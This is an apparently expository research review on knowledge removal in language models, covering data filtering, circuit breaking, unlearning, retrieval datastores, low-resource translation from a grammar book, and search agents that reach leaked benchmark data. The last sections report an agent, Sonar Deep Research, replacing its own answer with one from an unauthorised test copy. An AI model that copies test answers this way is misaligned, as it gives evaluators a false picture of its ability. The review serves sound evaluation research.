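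The argument also applies only to dangerous information. The fact that people could have found the information themselves doesn't reassure a publisher who objects to a chatbot using its articles, or someone whose personal data a chatbot retrieves and summarises for strangers.

### Safeguards that also block reading

Circuit breaking, which changes a model after training, did prevent the models from using the abstracts. After O'Brien and colleagues applied it to their filtered models, the models failed to answer the open-book questions correctly even though the answer was in the prompt.

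The method adds small sets of trainable weights at six of the model's layers, the successive stages in which it processes text. Training adjusts these weights to keep the model's internal activity the same on ordinary text. On text about the unwanted subject, it adjusts them to turn the activity at right angles to its original direction, so that later layers can no longer extract the information.

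Circuit breaking disrupts the model's processing of text about the unwanted subject. It blocks reading as well as recall because the model has to process a passage in its context before it can use it. Filtering has no comparable effect, since it only determines which examples the model learns from.

O'Brien and colleagues therefore describe the two methods as complementary. Filtering makes the knowledge hard to restore to the weights, and circuit breaking makes it harder for the model to use the knowledge when it appears in the context. None of the defences they tested worked in every setting.

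A model that is blocked from using removed documents in its context also gives no useful answer to a vaccine researcher who pastes in one of the same abstracts. O'Brien and colleagues note that a filtered model's ability to use such documents can be an advantage when a company keeps the weights private, because the company can decide which users' conversations may draw on the sensitive documents.

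### When unlearning damages reading

Developers want a model to still be able to use some kinds of removed text when a user supplies it. For example, a user might paste in a chapter of a copyrighted book that the model has unlearned and ask for a summary. Or a person whose income has been erased from the model might later ask for help with their own tax records. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearning preserves *contextual utility*, their term for the ability to use removed information when it is in the prompt.

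The researchers used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. Because the authors don't exist, a model can't have learned about them before the experiment. The researchers started with two chat models that had been fine-tuned on the author profiles, Gemma-2B-IT (about 2 billion parameters) and Qwen3-8B (about 8 billion). They then applied unlearning to some of the profiles, 5% in the main tests.

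The researchers then asked questions about the authors that had been unlearned, first without supporting text and then with the correct answer in the prompt. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, graded each response as right or wrong. A person also graded 120 of the responses and agreed with Claude on 97.5% of them.

All six unlearning methods made Gemma-2B-IT worse at answering questions with the text in its context, reducing its performance by 15.5% to 100% compared with the model before unlearning. On Qwen3-8B, one method did little damage and the other five reduced performance by 13.4% to 100%.

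One prompt stated that an author named Hina Ameen had grown up in Karachi and asked where she grew up. Gemma-2B-IT answered Tokyo after one kind of unlearning and produced a string of meaningless syllables after another. After a third, it correctly answered Karachi but invented a mother who worked as an environmental scientist.

Peng and colleagues examined three of the methods more closely:

- *NPO* (negative preference optimization) trains the model to give the correct answer a lower probability than the original model gave it.
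- *RMU* (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the model's internal activity on the unwanted text toward a random direction.
- *UNDIAL* trains the model toward new target probabilities for the unwanted text and doesn't directly penalise the correct answer.

The table gives the share of answers about the unlearned authors that the grader marked correct. The last two columns are for versions of the methods with an extra training term, which Peng and colleagues designed to preserve the model's ability to use documents in its context.

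| Model and method | Closed-book | Open-book | Closed-book, with extra term | Open-book, with extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT, NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2B-IT, RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-2B-IT, UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B, UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

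RMU removed the most recall but also damaged reading the most. UNDIAL damaged reading the least, but it left more recall than a model never trained on the profiles would have. The last two columns suggest that a developer doesn't have to choose between forgetting and reading. With the extra term, RMU still removed nearly all recall, and the models answered almost every question correctly when they had the text.

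### Why retraining spares reading and unlearning may not

When a developer trains a new model without certain documents, the model gets no practice at predicting their content, but no training step discourages it from using that content. The model still learns to read from the remaining text, where predicting what comes next often requires using something stated earlier in the passage. That skill isn't tied to one subject, so the model can apply it to a document it has never seen.

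Approximate unlearning starts with a model that has already learned the material and trains it to do badly on that material. RMU shows how this can go wrong. It adjusts the weights *θ* to make the following quantity as small as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \in F}\,\lVert h_\theta(t) - \rho \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{t \in R}\,\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_{\theta_0}(t) \rVert^2$$

In this formula, *t* is a text, *F* is the set of texts to forget, *R* is the set to retain, and *h* is the model's internal activity at one layer as it processes *t*. The vector *ρ* is random and fixed, *θ*<sub>0</sub> is the original weights, and *α* sets the balance between the two terms. The left term is small when every text in *F* produces the same meaningless activity. The right term is small when texts in *R* produce the same activity as they did under the original weights.

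The formula doesn't distinguish between recalling a fact and reading it. If the words "Hina Ameen" and "Karachi" now produce meaningless activations, they can do so even when a user has just typed them into the prompt, which leaves the later layers without usable information.

NPO also damages the model's ability to answer from retrieved text, but in a different way. It lowers the probability of the correct answer given the question alone, *p*(*y* | *x*; *θ*). The model uses the same weights to compute *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*; *θ*), the probability of that answer when the retrieved text *c* contains it. If NPO makes the model less likely to produce "Karachi" after a question about Hina Ameen, with or without the retrieved text, both probabilities fall.

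Peng and colleagues based these explanations on the training objectives and haven't traced the damage through the models' internal activity, but the results are consistent with them. UNDIAL, which doesn't directly penalise the right answer, did the least harm. RMU and circuit breaking work in much the same way. Both distort a model's internal activity on the unwanted text, and both stopped models from using that text in the prompt, an effect that O'Brien and colleagues wanted and Peng and colleagues wanted to avoid.

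The extra term tells the model what to do when the text is present. It compares the unlearned model with the original on questions that come with their supporting text:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,\,c)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, c; \theta)\;\Vert\;p(\cdot \mid x, c; \theta_0)\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and equals zero when they match. The sum runs over the *n* unlearned questions *x*, each with its supporting text *c*. Training now penalises the model both for recalling the answer without the text and for departing from the original model when given the text. Across the three methods in the table, this raised the average open-book score from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma-2B-IT and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen3-8B.

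The term did little harm to the models' performance on other questions. Closed-book scores hardly changed for RMU and UNDIAL, but NPO became slightly less effective at removing knowledge, and the share of correct closed-book answers rose by six percentage points on both models.

These near-perfect scores call for some caution because the extra term trains on the same unlearned questions and supporting texts that the main test uses. But in one worked example, the model trained using RMU with the extra term still answered correctly when Peng and colleagues paraphrased the text, and when they rewrote it so that the answer required a simple inference. In larger tests, they placed the answer in long, noisy paragraphs or mixed it with contradictory statements. Scores fell, but the models trained with the extra term still scored well above those without it.

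Peng and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the test on sales contracts between companies, where the facts overlap because one company signs contracts with several others. When they unlearned all contracts between one pair of companies, open-book scores were 0.65 after NPO, 0.25 after RMU and 0.95 after UNDIAL. With the extra term, all three reached 1.00. For a second pair, RMU rose from 0.00 to 0.80 and the others again reached 1.00.

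The contrast between retraining and unlearning still rests on separate experiments. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out a broad scientific subject and used multiple-choice questions, while Peng and colleagues unlearned a few invented people and graded written answers. But the difference is large, and it affects how developers should interpret a low open-book score. After filtering, a low score may mean that the model lacks the background to follow the text, whereas after approximate unlearning it may only mean that the unlearning damaged how the model processes certain words.

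### Designing a model to read what it never learned

*SILO Language Models* (Min, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that depends on a model being able to read text it never trained on. The model, SILO, trains only on text with little legal risk, and its datastore holds riskier copyrighted and private text, such as recent books, news and medical notes. Min, Hajishirzi and Zettlemoyer recommended the same separation of training data and datastore two years later.

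The researchers collected 228 billion tokens of text in the public domain or under permissive licences. They trained the main version of SILO, which has 1.3 billion parameters, on the less risky part of this collection, made up of public-domain text and permissively licensed software. This part was nearly 60% computer code and 27% legal text. It included 2.9 billion tokens of books, mostly old ones out of copyright, and very little news. They compared SILO with Pythia, a model of similar size trained with a similar amount of computation on an ordinary mixture of books, web pages and papers, much of it under copyright.

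The measure was *perplexity*, or how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Without a datastore, SILO almost matched Pythia on court opinions, with a perplexity of 5.7 compared with 5.6. On news, its perplexity was 23.3, compared with 12.0 for Pythia.

Min and colleagues then gave SILO access to a datastore in two ways. One was ordinary retrieval, in which a keyword search finds the most similar block of text and places it in the context. The other, *nearest-neighbour mixing*, changes the model's prediction without adding anything to the context.

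For nearest-neighbour mixing, the datastore has an entry for every token in its texts. Each entry consists of the token itself, *v*, and a vector *k* that represents the words before it. When SILO is about to predict a token, it computes a vector for the text so far, *x*, and looks for entries with similar vectors. The tokens in those entries show how similar passages continued:

$$P_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) \propto \sum_{(k,\,v)} \mathbb{1}[v = y]\; w\big(d(k, x)\big)$$

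The symbol 𝟙[*v* = *y*] equals 1 if the stored token is *y* and 0 otherwise, *d* is the distance between the two vectors, and *w* gives more weight to closer entries. A token thus gets a high probability if it followed many passages like the current one. The system mixes this with the language model's own prediction:

$$P(y \mid x) = \lambda\,P_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x) + (1 - \lambda)\,P_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x)$$

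The number *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the language model's own prediction counts. Suppose SILO is continuing a medical note and its weights give the name of a drug a probability of only 0.02. If the closest entries in the datastore give it 0.70 and *λ* is 0.5, the final probability is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.36. The drug's name is now a likely continuation, even though the model never trained on the notes in the datastore and none of them is in its context.

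The table shows perplexity on five of the eight kinds of text that Min and colleagues used to test the datastore, and the average over all eight.

| Text | SILO, no datastore | SILO, text in context | SILO, nearest-neighbour mixing | Pythia, no datastore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 23.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Company emails | 13.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
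| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 19.4 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| Books | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Average of all eight | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

Nearest-neighbour mixing lowered the average from 19.0 to 12.0, which closed 91% of the gap with Pythia. Placing text in the context closed 27%.

Results vary widely around the 91% average. SILO with mixing did better than Pythia on news, emails and clinical notes, which raises the average. It closed only about half of the gap on Wikipedia and 28% on books. Clinical notes and company emails may suit the method because they tend to repeat stock phrases that the system can look up, while the next sentence of a novel rarely appears in any other book.

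The datastores also had an advantage over a general search tool. Min and colleagues built a separate datastore for each kind of text, so SILO consulted news when it was predicting news. They leave combining all subjects into one datastore for future work.

The modest gain from placing text in the context doesn't contradict the open-book results of O'Brien and colleagues, because the two experiments measured different things. In the open-book test, an abstract always contained the answer, and the model only had to choose the right option. SILO was measured by perplexity, which counts every word, and its search supplied one block of similar text that often wouldn't contain the next word. SILO also wasn't trained to use retrieved text, and Min and colleagues suggest such training as an improvement.

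The datastore improved classification as well as text prediction. On ten tests of sorting texts into categories, such as positive and negative reviews, SILO averaged 57.0% without a datastore and 71.1% with nearest-neighbour mixing. Pythia averaged 70.8%.

Nearest-neighbour mixing is slower than placing text in the context and needs more memory, with up to a billion vectors in each datastore. It also requires access to the model's internal vectors and output probabilities. Anyone can paste text into a prompt, even if a company offers the model only through a website. Removed documents therefore more commonly reach a model through its context, although mixing worked better in these tests.

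Larger datastores improved both methods, and the gains came faster for SILO than for Pythia, which had already trained on similar text. This agrees with the formula for *P*(use), in which retrieval adds more when recall is low.

But the datastore didn't make up for everything missing from training. To find the source of the remaining gap, Min and colleagues replaced parts of SILO with Pythia. The results improved slightly when Pythia computed only the vectors for finding similar passages, and much more when it made the language model's share of the prediction. Most of the remaining gap therefore came from the weights that generate text, which had been trained mainly on code and law.

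## What a model must already know to use what it reads

The gap that remained with SILO's datastore suggests that *u*, the probability that a model correctly uses what it has found, depends on the model's weights as well as on the text. How much the weights matter depends on what the model has to do with the text.

Copying is the easiest case. If someone asks what dose lowered blood pressure and an abstract gives it as 40 milligrams, the model only has to match the question to a sentence. The open-book questions that O'Brien and colleagues used were close to this kind of copying. Combining passages is harder. If one page gives a dose per kilogram and another gives the patient's weight, the model has to find both numbers, recognize that the dose applies to that patient, and multiply.

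Applying a text can require knowledge or skill that the text doesn't supply. A knitter can follow a pattern that reads "k2tog, yo" without further explanation. Anyone else needs a glossary, and someone who has never knitted will probably make mistakes even with one. Scientific papers leave out a similar amount of background because scientists write them for colleagues.

To test how far a model can get without this background, researchers need a subject that barely appeared in its training data but has good written materials. A language with few speakers and a thorough grammar book nearly meets both conditions.

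### Translating Kalamang from a book

Kalamang, a language spoken in Indonesian Papua, has almost no presence on the web. The linguist Eline Visser published a grammar of it, about 500 pages long, in 2022. Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues turned the grammar into a translation test in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023). *Cartridges* (2025) lists the test materials as the grammar, a bilingual word list and 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations. The model gets some or all of these materials in its context, then translates 50 new sentences in each direction.

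The score, chrF, measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. It gives partial credit for a nearly correct word. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports the original result for translation into Kalamang as 45.8. A linguist scored 57.0 on the same task. The models of the time couldn't fit the whole grammar into their context. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro later could, and it scored 59.1.

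*MiniMax-01* (2025), a technical report on the model MiniMax-Text-01, gives scores for six models with and without the materials. The prompts that included part or all of the book also included the 375 sentence pairs.

| Model | No materials | Half the book | Whole book |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.9 | 54.3 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.2 | 53.6 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.8 | 53.7 | 57.9 |
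| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.2 | 49.5 | 53.3 |
| Qwen-Long | 16.6 | 48.5 | 45.9 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 6.0 | 51.7 | 51.6 |

MiniMax's developers searched their training data and found very little about Kalamang. Their model scored 14 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the materials, but only 2 points below it with half the book. This looks much like the open-book result for filtered models, since a model with almost no recall of a subject came close to one that may have had more. However, it is not a filtering experiment, because the models differ in many other ways.

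The developers suspected that their competitors had trained on more Kalamang text, but they had no way to check. The same suspicion is reasonable for newer models, because the grammar has been public since 2022 and the benchmark since 2023. A high score from a current model would therefore be weaker evidence of reading ability.

A longer text didn't always help. Qwen-Long did worse with the whole book than with half of it. So did both models on Meta's *Llama 4* page, where the score for translating into Kalamang fell from 54.0 to 50.8 for Maverick and from 42.2 to 39.7 for Scout.

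### Examples and explanations

A grammar book contains explanations of how a language works and example sentences with translations. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) gave each part separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored its translations with chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words and so partly accounts for word order.

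| Material in the context | Into Kalamang | Into English | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 | 0 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 | 99,600 |
| Only the book's example sentences and word pairs | 30.8 | 34.7 | 18,300 |
| Only the book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 | 81,300 |
| Only the separate word list | 29.1 | 27.9 | 9,000 |
| Five similar examples for each word to translate | 38.9 | 33.4 | 800 |

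The example sentences take up less than a fifth of the book but account for most of its benefit. When Aycock and colleagues laid them out neatly with a word-by-word analysis, the score for translation into Kalamang reached 33.7, within a point of the score with the whole book. A small translation model that they fine-tuned on the same sentences scored 34.2.

The explanations alone still doubled the score for translation into Kalamang, from 11.0 to 22.6. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to the Kalamang words scattered through them. Across their prompts, the score rose with the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt, and the explanations had no significant effect beyond that. But this is only a correlation across a modest number of prompts, and prompts with more explanation usually contain more Kalamang words too.

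They also criticise the original test because its sentences were few, short and easy, and because the human translator could have learned from them while translating. The grammar describes the language for linguists and doesn't teach it to learners.

Later work mostly agrees that example sentences help more than grammar. Shaw and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on Kalamang translation and measured a chrF of 17.4 with no materials, 44.7 with the grammar, 56.7 with sentence pairs and 58.2 with both. The last two scores are too close to tell apart. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model to translate other languages using different combinations of materials, then tested them on Kalamang. The score for translating into Kalamang was 34.6 with all the materials, 33.2 without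 grammar passages, 27.3 without example sentences and 26.3 without dictionary entries.

### Following rules that no model has seen

Perhaps the models could follow explanations if these were clearer. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, tested this with invented languages, which can't have been in any model's training data. They gave the model a complete set of paired rules and no example translations. One rule might be

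$$\text{VP} \to \langle \text{VB NP},\ \text{NP VB} \rangle$$

This means a verb phrase (VP) is a verb (VB) followed by a noun phrase (NP) in one language, and a noun phrase followed by a verb in the other. In their English-Japanese example, adding rules for the individual words turns "I open the box" into "watashi wa hako wo akemasu", with the verb last.

GPT-5 translated almost perfectly with the smallest grammars and the shortest sentences, so a model can translate from explicit rules alone. Petty and colleagues say this qualifies Aycock and colleagues' finding. The two results are compatible, since a short list of exact rules is much easier to apply than hundreds of pages of prose, and GPT-5 is a newer model.

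But accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew towards several thousand rules, about the size needed for a human language. It also dropped noticeably for sentences of more than 20 words. Changing the word order made almost no difference. GPT-5's most common mistakes were choosing the wrong word from the new vocabulary, leaving a word untranslated and omitting words.

Some simple arithmetic shows why length matters. If a task takes *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *q*, independently of the others, then

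$$u = q^n$$

With a per-step success rate of *q* = 0.98, the model completes a 10-step task 82% of the time and a 50-step task 36% of the time. Reading a specialist text without background adds steps, because the model must look up every unfamiliar term and find the right entry. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) describes earlier work in which finding the relevant rule was a bottleneck and complex rules caused further problems.

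Shaw and colleagues tried a harder and more realistic translation task in Kanuri, a language with about 9.7 million speakers and little digital text. They used a 373-page grammar they had scanned themselves, a dictionary, and 2,001 sentence pairs from the grammar. The test sentences covered everyday and humanitarian topics and were longer than typical textbook examples. On the everyday set, GPT-4.1 scored 13.6 without any of these materials, 17.7 with the full grammar and 19.2 with the sentence pairs. A linguist who didn't know Kanuri scored 19.3 with the grammar and dictionary.

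Native speakers then translated the results back into English, and an evaluator compared their meaning with that of native speakers' translations. On a scale where 100 means the evaluator preferred the two equally often, GPT-4.1 scored 29 with the sentence pairs and the linguist scored 27. One sentence about avoiding a person who shouts in public became advice about someone who investigates where meetings take place.

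Both the linguist and the model scored low, which suggests that the difficulty lay partly in the materials. They don't contain everything a fluent speaker knows. Some laboratory skills may be similar, because a written protocol leaves out much of what an experienced person would do.

### Facts that appear rarely in training

Translation requires a whole system of words and rules, but many questions can be answered with one fact. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) estimated how many training documents a model needs to learn such a fact. For each trivia question, they counted the documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

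They also retrained a smaller model after deleting the relevant documents for some questions. Accuracy dropped clearly on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The original model had already done poorly on questions with few, so there was little recall to remove. A developer who deletes an obscure document may therefore see almost no change in closed-book scores.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, also found that retrieval helped most with rare facts. They asked models about people, places and works of varying popularity. Increasing model size improved recall of popular subjects much more than of obscure ones, for which retrieval gave even small models a large advantage. On popular subjects, a misleading retrieved passage could turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

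Those experiments used models that are now old, and current models recall far more. Developers still use search to supply what the models can't recall. The makers of MiniMax-Text-01 trained their chatbot to search on roughly 30–40% of users' queries and to skip the search when it could already answer. On their own test of user requests, search raised the score from 58% to 71.5%. That test mixed many kinds of request, so the gain doesn't measure how much search helps with rare facts specifically.

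Poor recall of a fact does little to stop a model from using it when a text states it plainly. The model has already learned what a birthplace or an opening date is, and lacks only the particular value.

### When the page and the weights disagree

A retrieved page can contradict what the model learned in training. One way to think about the outcome is with Bayes' rule, which gives the odds between two answers *A* and *B* after reading a page *c*:

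$$\frac{p(A \mid c)}{p(B \mid c)} = \frac{p(A)}{p(B)} \times \frac{p(c \mid A)}{p(c \mid B)}$$

Suppose the correct dose of a drug is *A*, but a page gives it as *B*, and that such a page is five times as likely to exist if *B* is correct as if *A* is. A reader whose earlier knowledge favours *A* by 9 to 1 still favours it by 9 to 5 after reading the page, while a reader with no earlier opinion ends up favouring *B* by 5 to 1.

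In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) gave six leading models passages containing altered facts, such as wrong drug doses and sporting records. The models often abandoned a correct answer for the wrong one in the passage, in some cases more than 60% of the time. They were less likely to do so when the altered value was far from the truth, and more likely when they had been unsure of their original answer.

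Training can interfere with a model's use of its prompt even when the weights contain no conflicting answer. Petty and colleagues wrote some of their invented languages in Hebrew script with vowel marks, and GPT-5 didn't translate a single sentence correctly, although the prompt contained every word it needed. It did better in Hebrew without the marks, better still in Cyrillic and best in Latin script. Petty and colleagues suggest that models tend towards character sequences that were common in training. Difficulty copying unfamiliar characters could also explain part of the result.

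Further training can make a model worse at using its context. Šnajdr and colleagues fine-tuned a model on correct translations, mainly from varieties of Romansh, a Swiss language, and then gave it dictionaries and examples for five unrelated languages. Its average score fell from 18 before the fine-tuning to 9. When they instead rewarded the model for good translations of the same training sentences, it scored 27. Both versions had trained with materials in the prompt, so the difference came from the training method. A researcher judging whether a filtered model can read therefore has to consider its later training as well as the filter.

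Removing a subject from the training data takes away the model's grounds for doubting a page about it. If the pattern in *ClashEval* carries over, a filtered model will follow retrieved text on that subject more readily than an unfiltered one. This would help it use an accurate paper but also make it easier to mislead with a bad one. *ClashEval* didn't include filtered models, so this is a prediction.

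### Removing one document and removing a field

If a developer removes a single virology paper from the training data, the model still learns virology from thousands of others. It learns the terms, the standard methods and which results would be surprising. If a search later puts the paper in the model's context, *u* should be almost as high as if the developer had left the paper in.

The biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues removed much more but left most general biology in place. It targeted six areas, including the genetic engineering of viruses and research on viruses that could cause pandemics. A model trained on the remaining text could still learn what a cell, a gene or a mutation is, which is enough to follow many abstracts.

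Rathi and Radford removed medicine as a whole from training. When their token-filtered models answered common health questions, another language model rated the answers about a tenth as correct as an unfiltered model's, and a quarter as relevant and coherent. A model that mistakes a bone cyst for a kind of bacteria may correctly copy a treatment's name from a paper and still be wrong about what the treatment does.

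The way a developer filters training data could also affect how well a model uses what it reads. Rathi and Radford warn that a model trained with loss masking may still learn something about medical words from seeing them in context. A model that saw only placeholders can't learn about the words this way, so it should be worse at reading medical text. They didn't compare how well the two kinds of model read such text.

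In the earlier invented example, a model that always searches still used the removed material 73% of the time. If losing background knowledge also lowered *u* from 0.9 to 0.3, the formula for *P*(use) would give 28%.

The Kalamang results suggest an outcome in between. Given a word list and examples, models translated short sentences fairly well in a language they hardly knew, so putting a medical dictionary and some worked cases in the context might restore part of the missing background. But those models could rely on English for half of the task, and the results for Kanuri and for large invented grammars were much worse. Reading a medical paper can also require knowledge of hundreds of terms and a sense of which findings matter, and a dictionary doesn't supply that sense.

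No published experiment appears to have tested a filtered model on a hard open-book task, such as combining several papers, finding the error in a method or adapting a procedure to new conditions. A useful test would give filtered and unfiltered models the same problems, first with only the relevant papers and then with a textbook as well. If the textbook closed the gap between them, the filter would have removed background knowledge that a search can supply. If a gap remained, the filtered model would lack something it can't easily get from reading.

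Such a test is difficult because the existing filtered models are small. Rathi and Radford's largest models had 1.8 billion parameters and did poorly on medical questions even without a filter, unless they were trained on especially educational web pages. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model was also weak in the subject they filtered. Such models would probably fail a demanding open-book task with or without the filter, so the experiment needs much larger models, each trained from scratch at much greater cost.

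## Whether a search tool finds the removed document

In the reading experiments, researchers gave the model the text it needed. A search agent has to find that text first, and it can fail to do so no matter how well it reads. In the formula for *P*(use), finding the text depends on *s*, the probability that the model searches, and *f*, the probability that the search finds the material.

Much of the evidence about *f* comes from public benchmarks. Developers try to leave these tests out of training because a model that has memorised the answers can score well without the ability being tested. Benchmarks are easy to trace, since a researcher can search an agent's log for the exact wording of a question.

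### From the question to the page

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, write an agent's work on a question as a sequence:

$$\mathcal{H}_T = \{q, (\tau_0, a_0, o_0), (\tau_1, a_1, o_1), \ldots, (\tau_T, a_T)\}$$

Here *q* is the question, *τ* is the reasoning the model writes at each turn, *a* is the action it takes and *o* is the result. The last action, *a*<sub>T</sub>, is the answer. Every other action is either a search, which returns a ranked list of links with short snippets, or a visit, which opens one of the links and extracts what seems relevant. A document can drop out of the process at any turn.

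Pathirage and Srijomkwan found that an unfamiliar question usually prompts an agent to search. However, if the model generates a confident wrong answer from its weights, the agent may not search at all.

If the agent does search, its query has to resemble the document. A keyword engine looks for shared words, so a search for "losing your sense of smell after a cold" can miss a paper that only uses the term "post-viral anosmia". An engine that compares vectors can match different words with similar meanings, but a vague query still tends to return loosely related documents.

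The engine can only return pages in its index, and a page may be missing because the site's owner blocked the engine's crawler. The agent also sees only the top-ranked results. In the *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests, each search returned at most ten links. The agent chooses which links to open by title and snippet, so it may skip a useful page with an unhelpful snippet.

An agent may open a page but fail to get its text because the page requires a subscription or login, or because the tool can't process its format. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) found in *Search-Time Data Contamination* that Claude, Gemini and OpenAI agents almost never retrieved links to Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets. The team suspects that several of the search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. Perplexity's agents did retrieve such links.

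When a page doesn't help, the agent can revise its query and try again until it runs out of steps or context. Some agents do this better than others. The chatbots that Amani and colleagues studied took new search terms from the pages they found, but the agents in *LiveBrowseComp* often just rephrased a query that had failed.

### Copies of a missing original

The agent needs the content of a document, which may also appear in a copy, a quotation, a summary or a forum thread. If the search finds source *i* with probability *f*<sub>i</sub>, independently of the others, the probability that it finds at least one is

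$$f = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{m} (1 - f_i)$$

Suppose a search has a 30% chance of finding a document and the same chance of finding each of its five copies. If these chances are independent, the search finds at least one of the six 88% of the time. If the owner takes down the original, that falls only to 83%. Both real figures are probably lower, because a query that misses one copy is likely to miss others with the same wording.

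Users must request access on Hugging Face before they can see the questions in two well-known benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and GPQA. But anyone with access can upload the data again without this restriction, and Han and colleagues traced the leaks they observed to such copies. They add that publishing an agent's search logs can spread the questions further.

In *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) proposed a stronger barrier. They advised researchers to encrypt test files and publish the key next to them, so that a person can still open the files but a crawler that collects text automatically gets only scrambled characters. They also recommended a licence that forbids redistributing the data unencrypted. The plan assumed that everyone involved wanted clean tests and that automatic collection was the only threat. A search agent is more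 flexible than a crawler, and Han and colleagues expect that more capable agents may get past simple gates and encryption.

### Canary strings

A *canary string* is a unique sequence of characters that the creator of a test places in its files, so that developers can search their training data for the string and drop every document that contains it. The practice became known through BIG-bench, a large collection of language model tests from 2022, whose creators asked that both the tasks and discussions of them include one particular string.

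Filtering by canary string only works if test creators add the string and developers act on it. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU, four tests that contribute to widely used rankings, have no canary string. The forum post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists several models that could reproduce the BIG-bench string, including GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the string must have been in their training data. This doesn't prove that the models trained on the test questions, because the string also appears in blog posts about AI evaluation.

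Google doesn't filter on canary strings. In a comment on the post, someone with direct knowledge of Gemini defends this choice, saying that Google instead removes text containing the benchmark questions. That would also catch copies without the string, though nobody outside the company can easily check how well it works.

A canary string does not keep a document out of search results. Developers look for the string when they assemble the training set, which determines the weights *θ*. A search engine has no reason to exclude a page because of a string meant for developers, so the page can still appear in the results and enter the context *c*. A search tool could discard any page that contains a known canary string, but it would miss copies from which someone had removed the string, and Han and colleagues found such copies of HLE and GPQA.

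Canary strings can still help detect a leak during a test. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) proposes hiding random values in any source that an agent might read to cheat. If the agent reproduces one, the evaluator knows it read that source and can reject the score.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies leaks by the safeguard each one defeats, and finds that web retrieval defeats every safeguard on the training side. Even a test published after a model's training ended is exposed, since the agent can find it on the day of the evaluation. The paper concludes that a benchmark's creators can't certify in advance that it is free of leaks through retrieval. Whoever runs the test has to check the log of each run.

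### How often agents reached the test data

Han and colleagues were the first to study search-time contamination, in which an agent finds a test's questions or answers on the web while taking the test. Between May and June 2025, they gave three tests to three of Perplexity's search agents. HLE has 2,500 expert-written questions across many fields, SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, and GPQA has 448 graduate-level science questions, which each agent answered four times. The researchers counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a Hugging Face URL containing the test's name.

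| Agent | HLE | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.4% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.4% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.4% | 1.0% | 4.2% |

In one case, Sonar Deep Research worked out its own answer, found a different one in an unauthorised copy of HLE and used that instead. Its accuracy on HLE was about 20 percentage points higher on contaminated questions than on the rest. The contaminated questions could have been easier, so the researchers reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%, which is good evidence that the copies caused part of the advantage.

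The drop applied to only 3.4% of HLE questions, so even if it was a full 15 percentage points, it changed the overall score by about half a point, which can still matter in a close ranking.

Sonar Deep Research scored roughly three times as high on HLE with search as without it, and blocking all of Hugging Face removed only a small part of that gain. Much of the rest may have come from legitimate sources, such as a textbook page that explains the subject. Some may have come from papers and blogs that repeated the questions, which the address check would have missed.

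Han and colleagues restricted the search to pages dated before each test's release to estimate how much of the gain from search came from later copies and discussions. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search but still well above those with no search. Later pages therefore seem to have helped, though the filter relied on page dates, which some pages lack.

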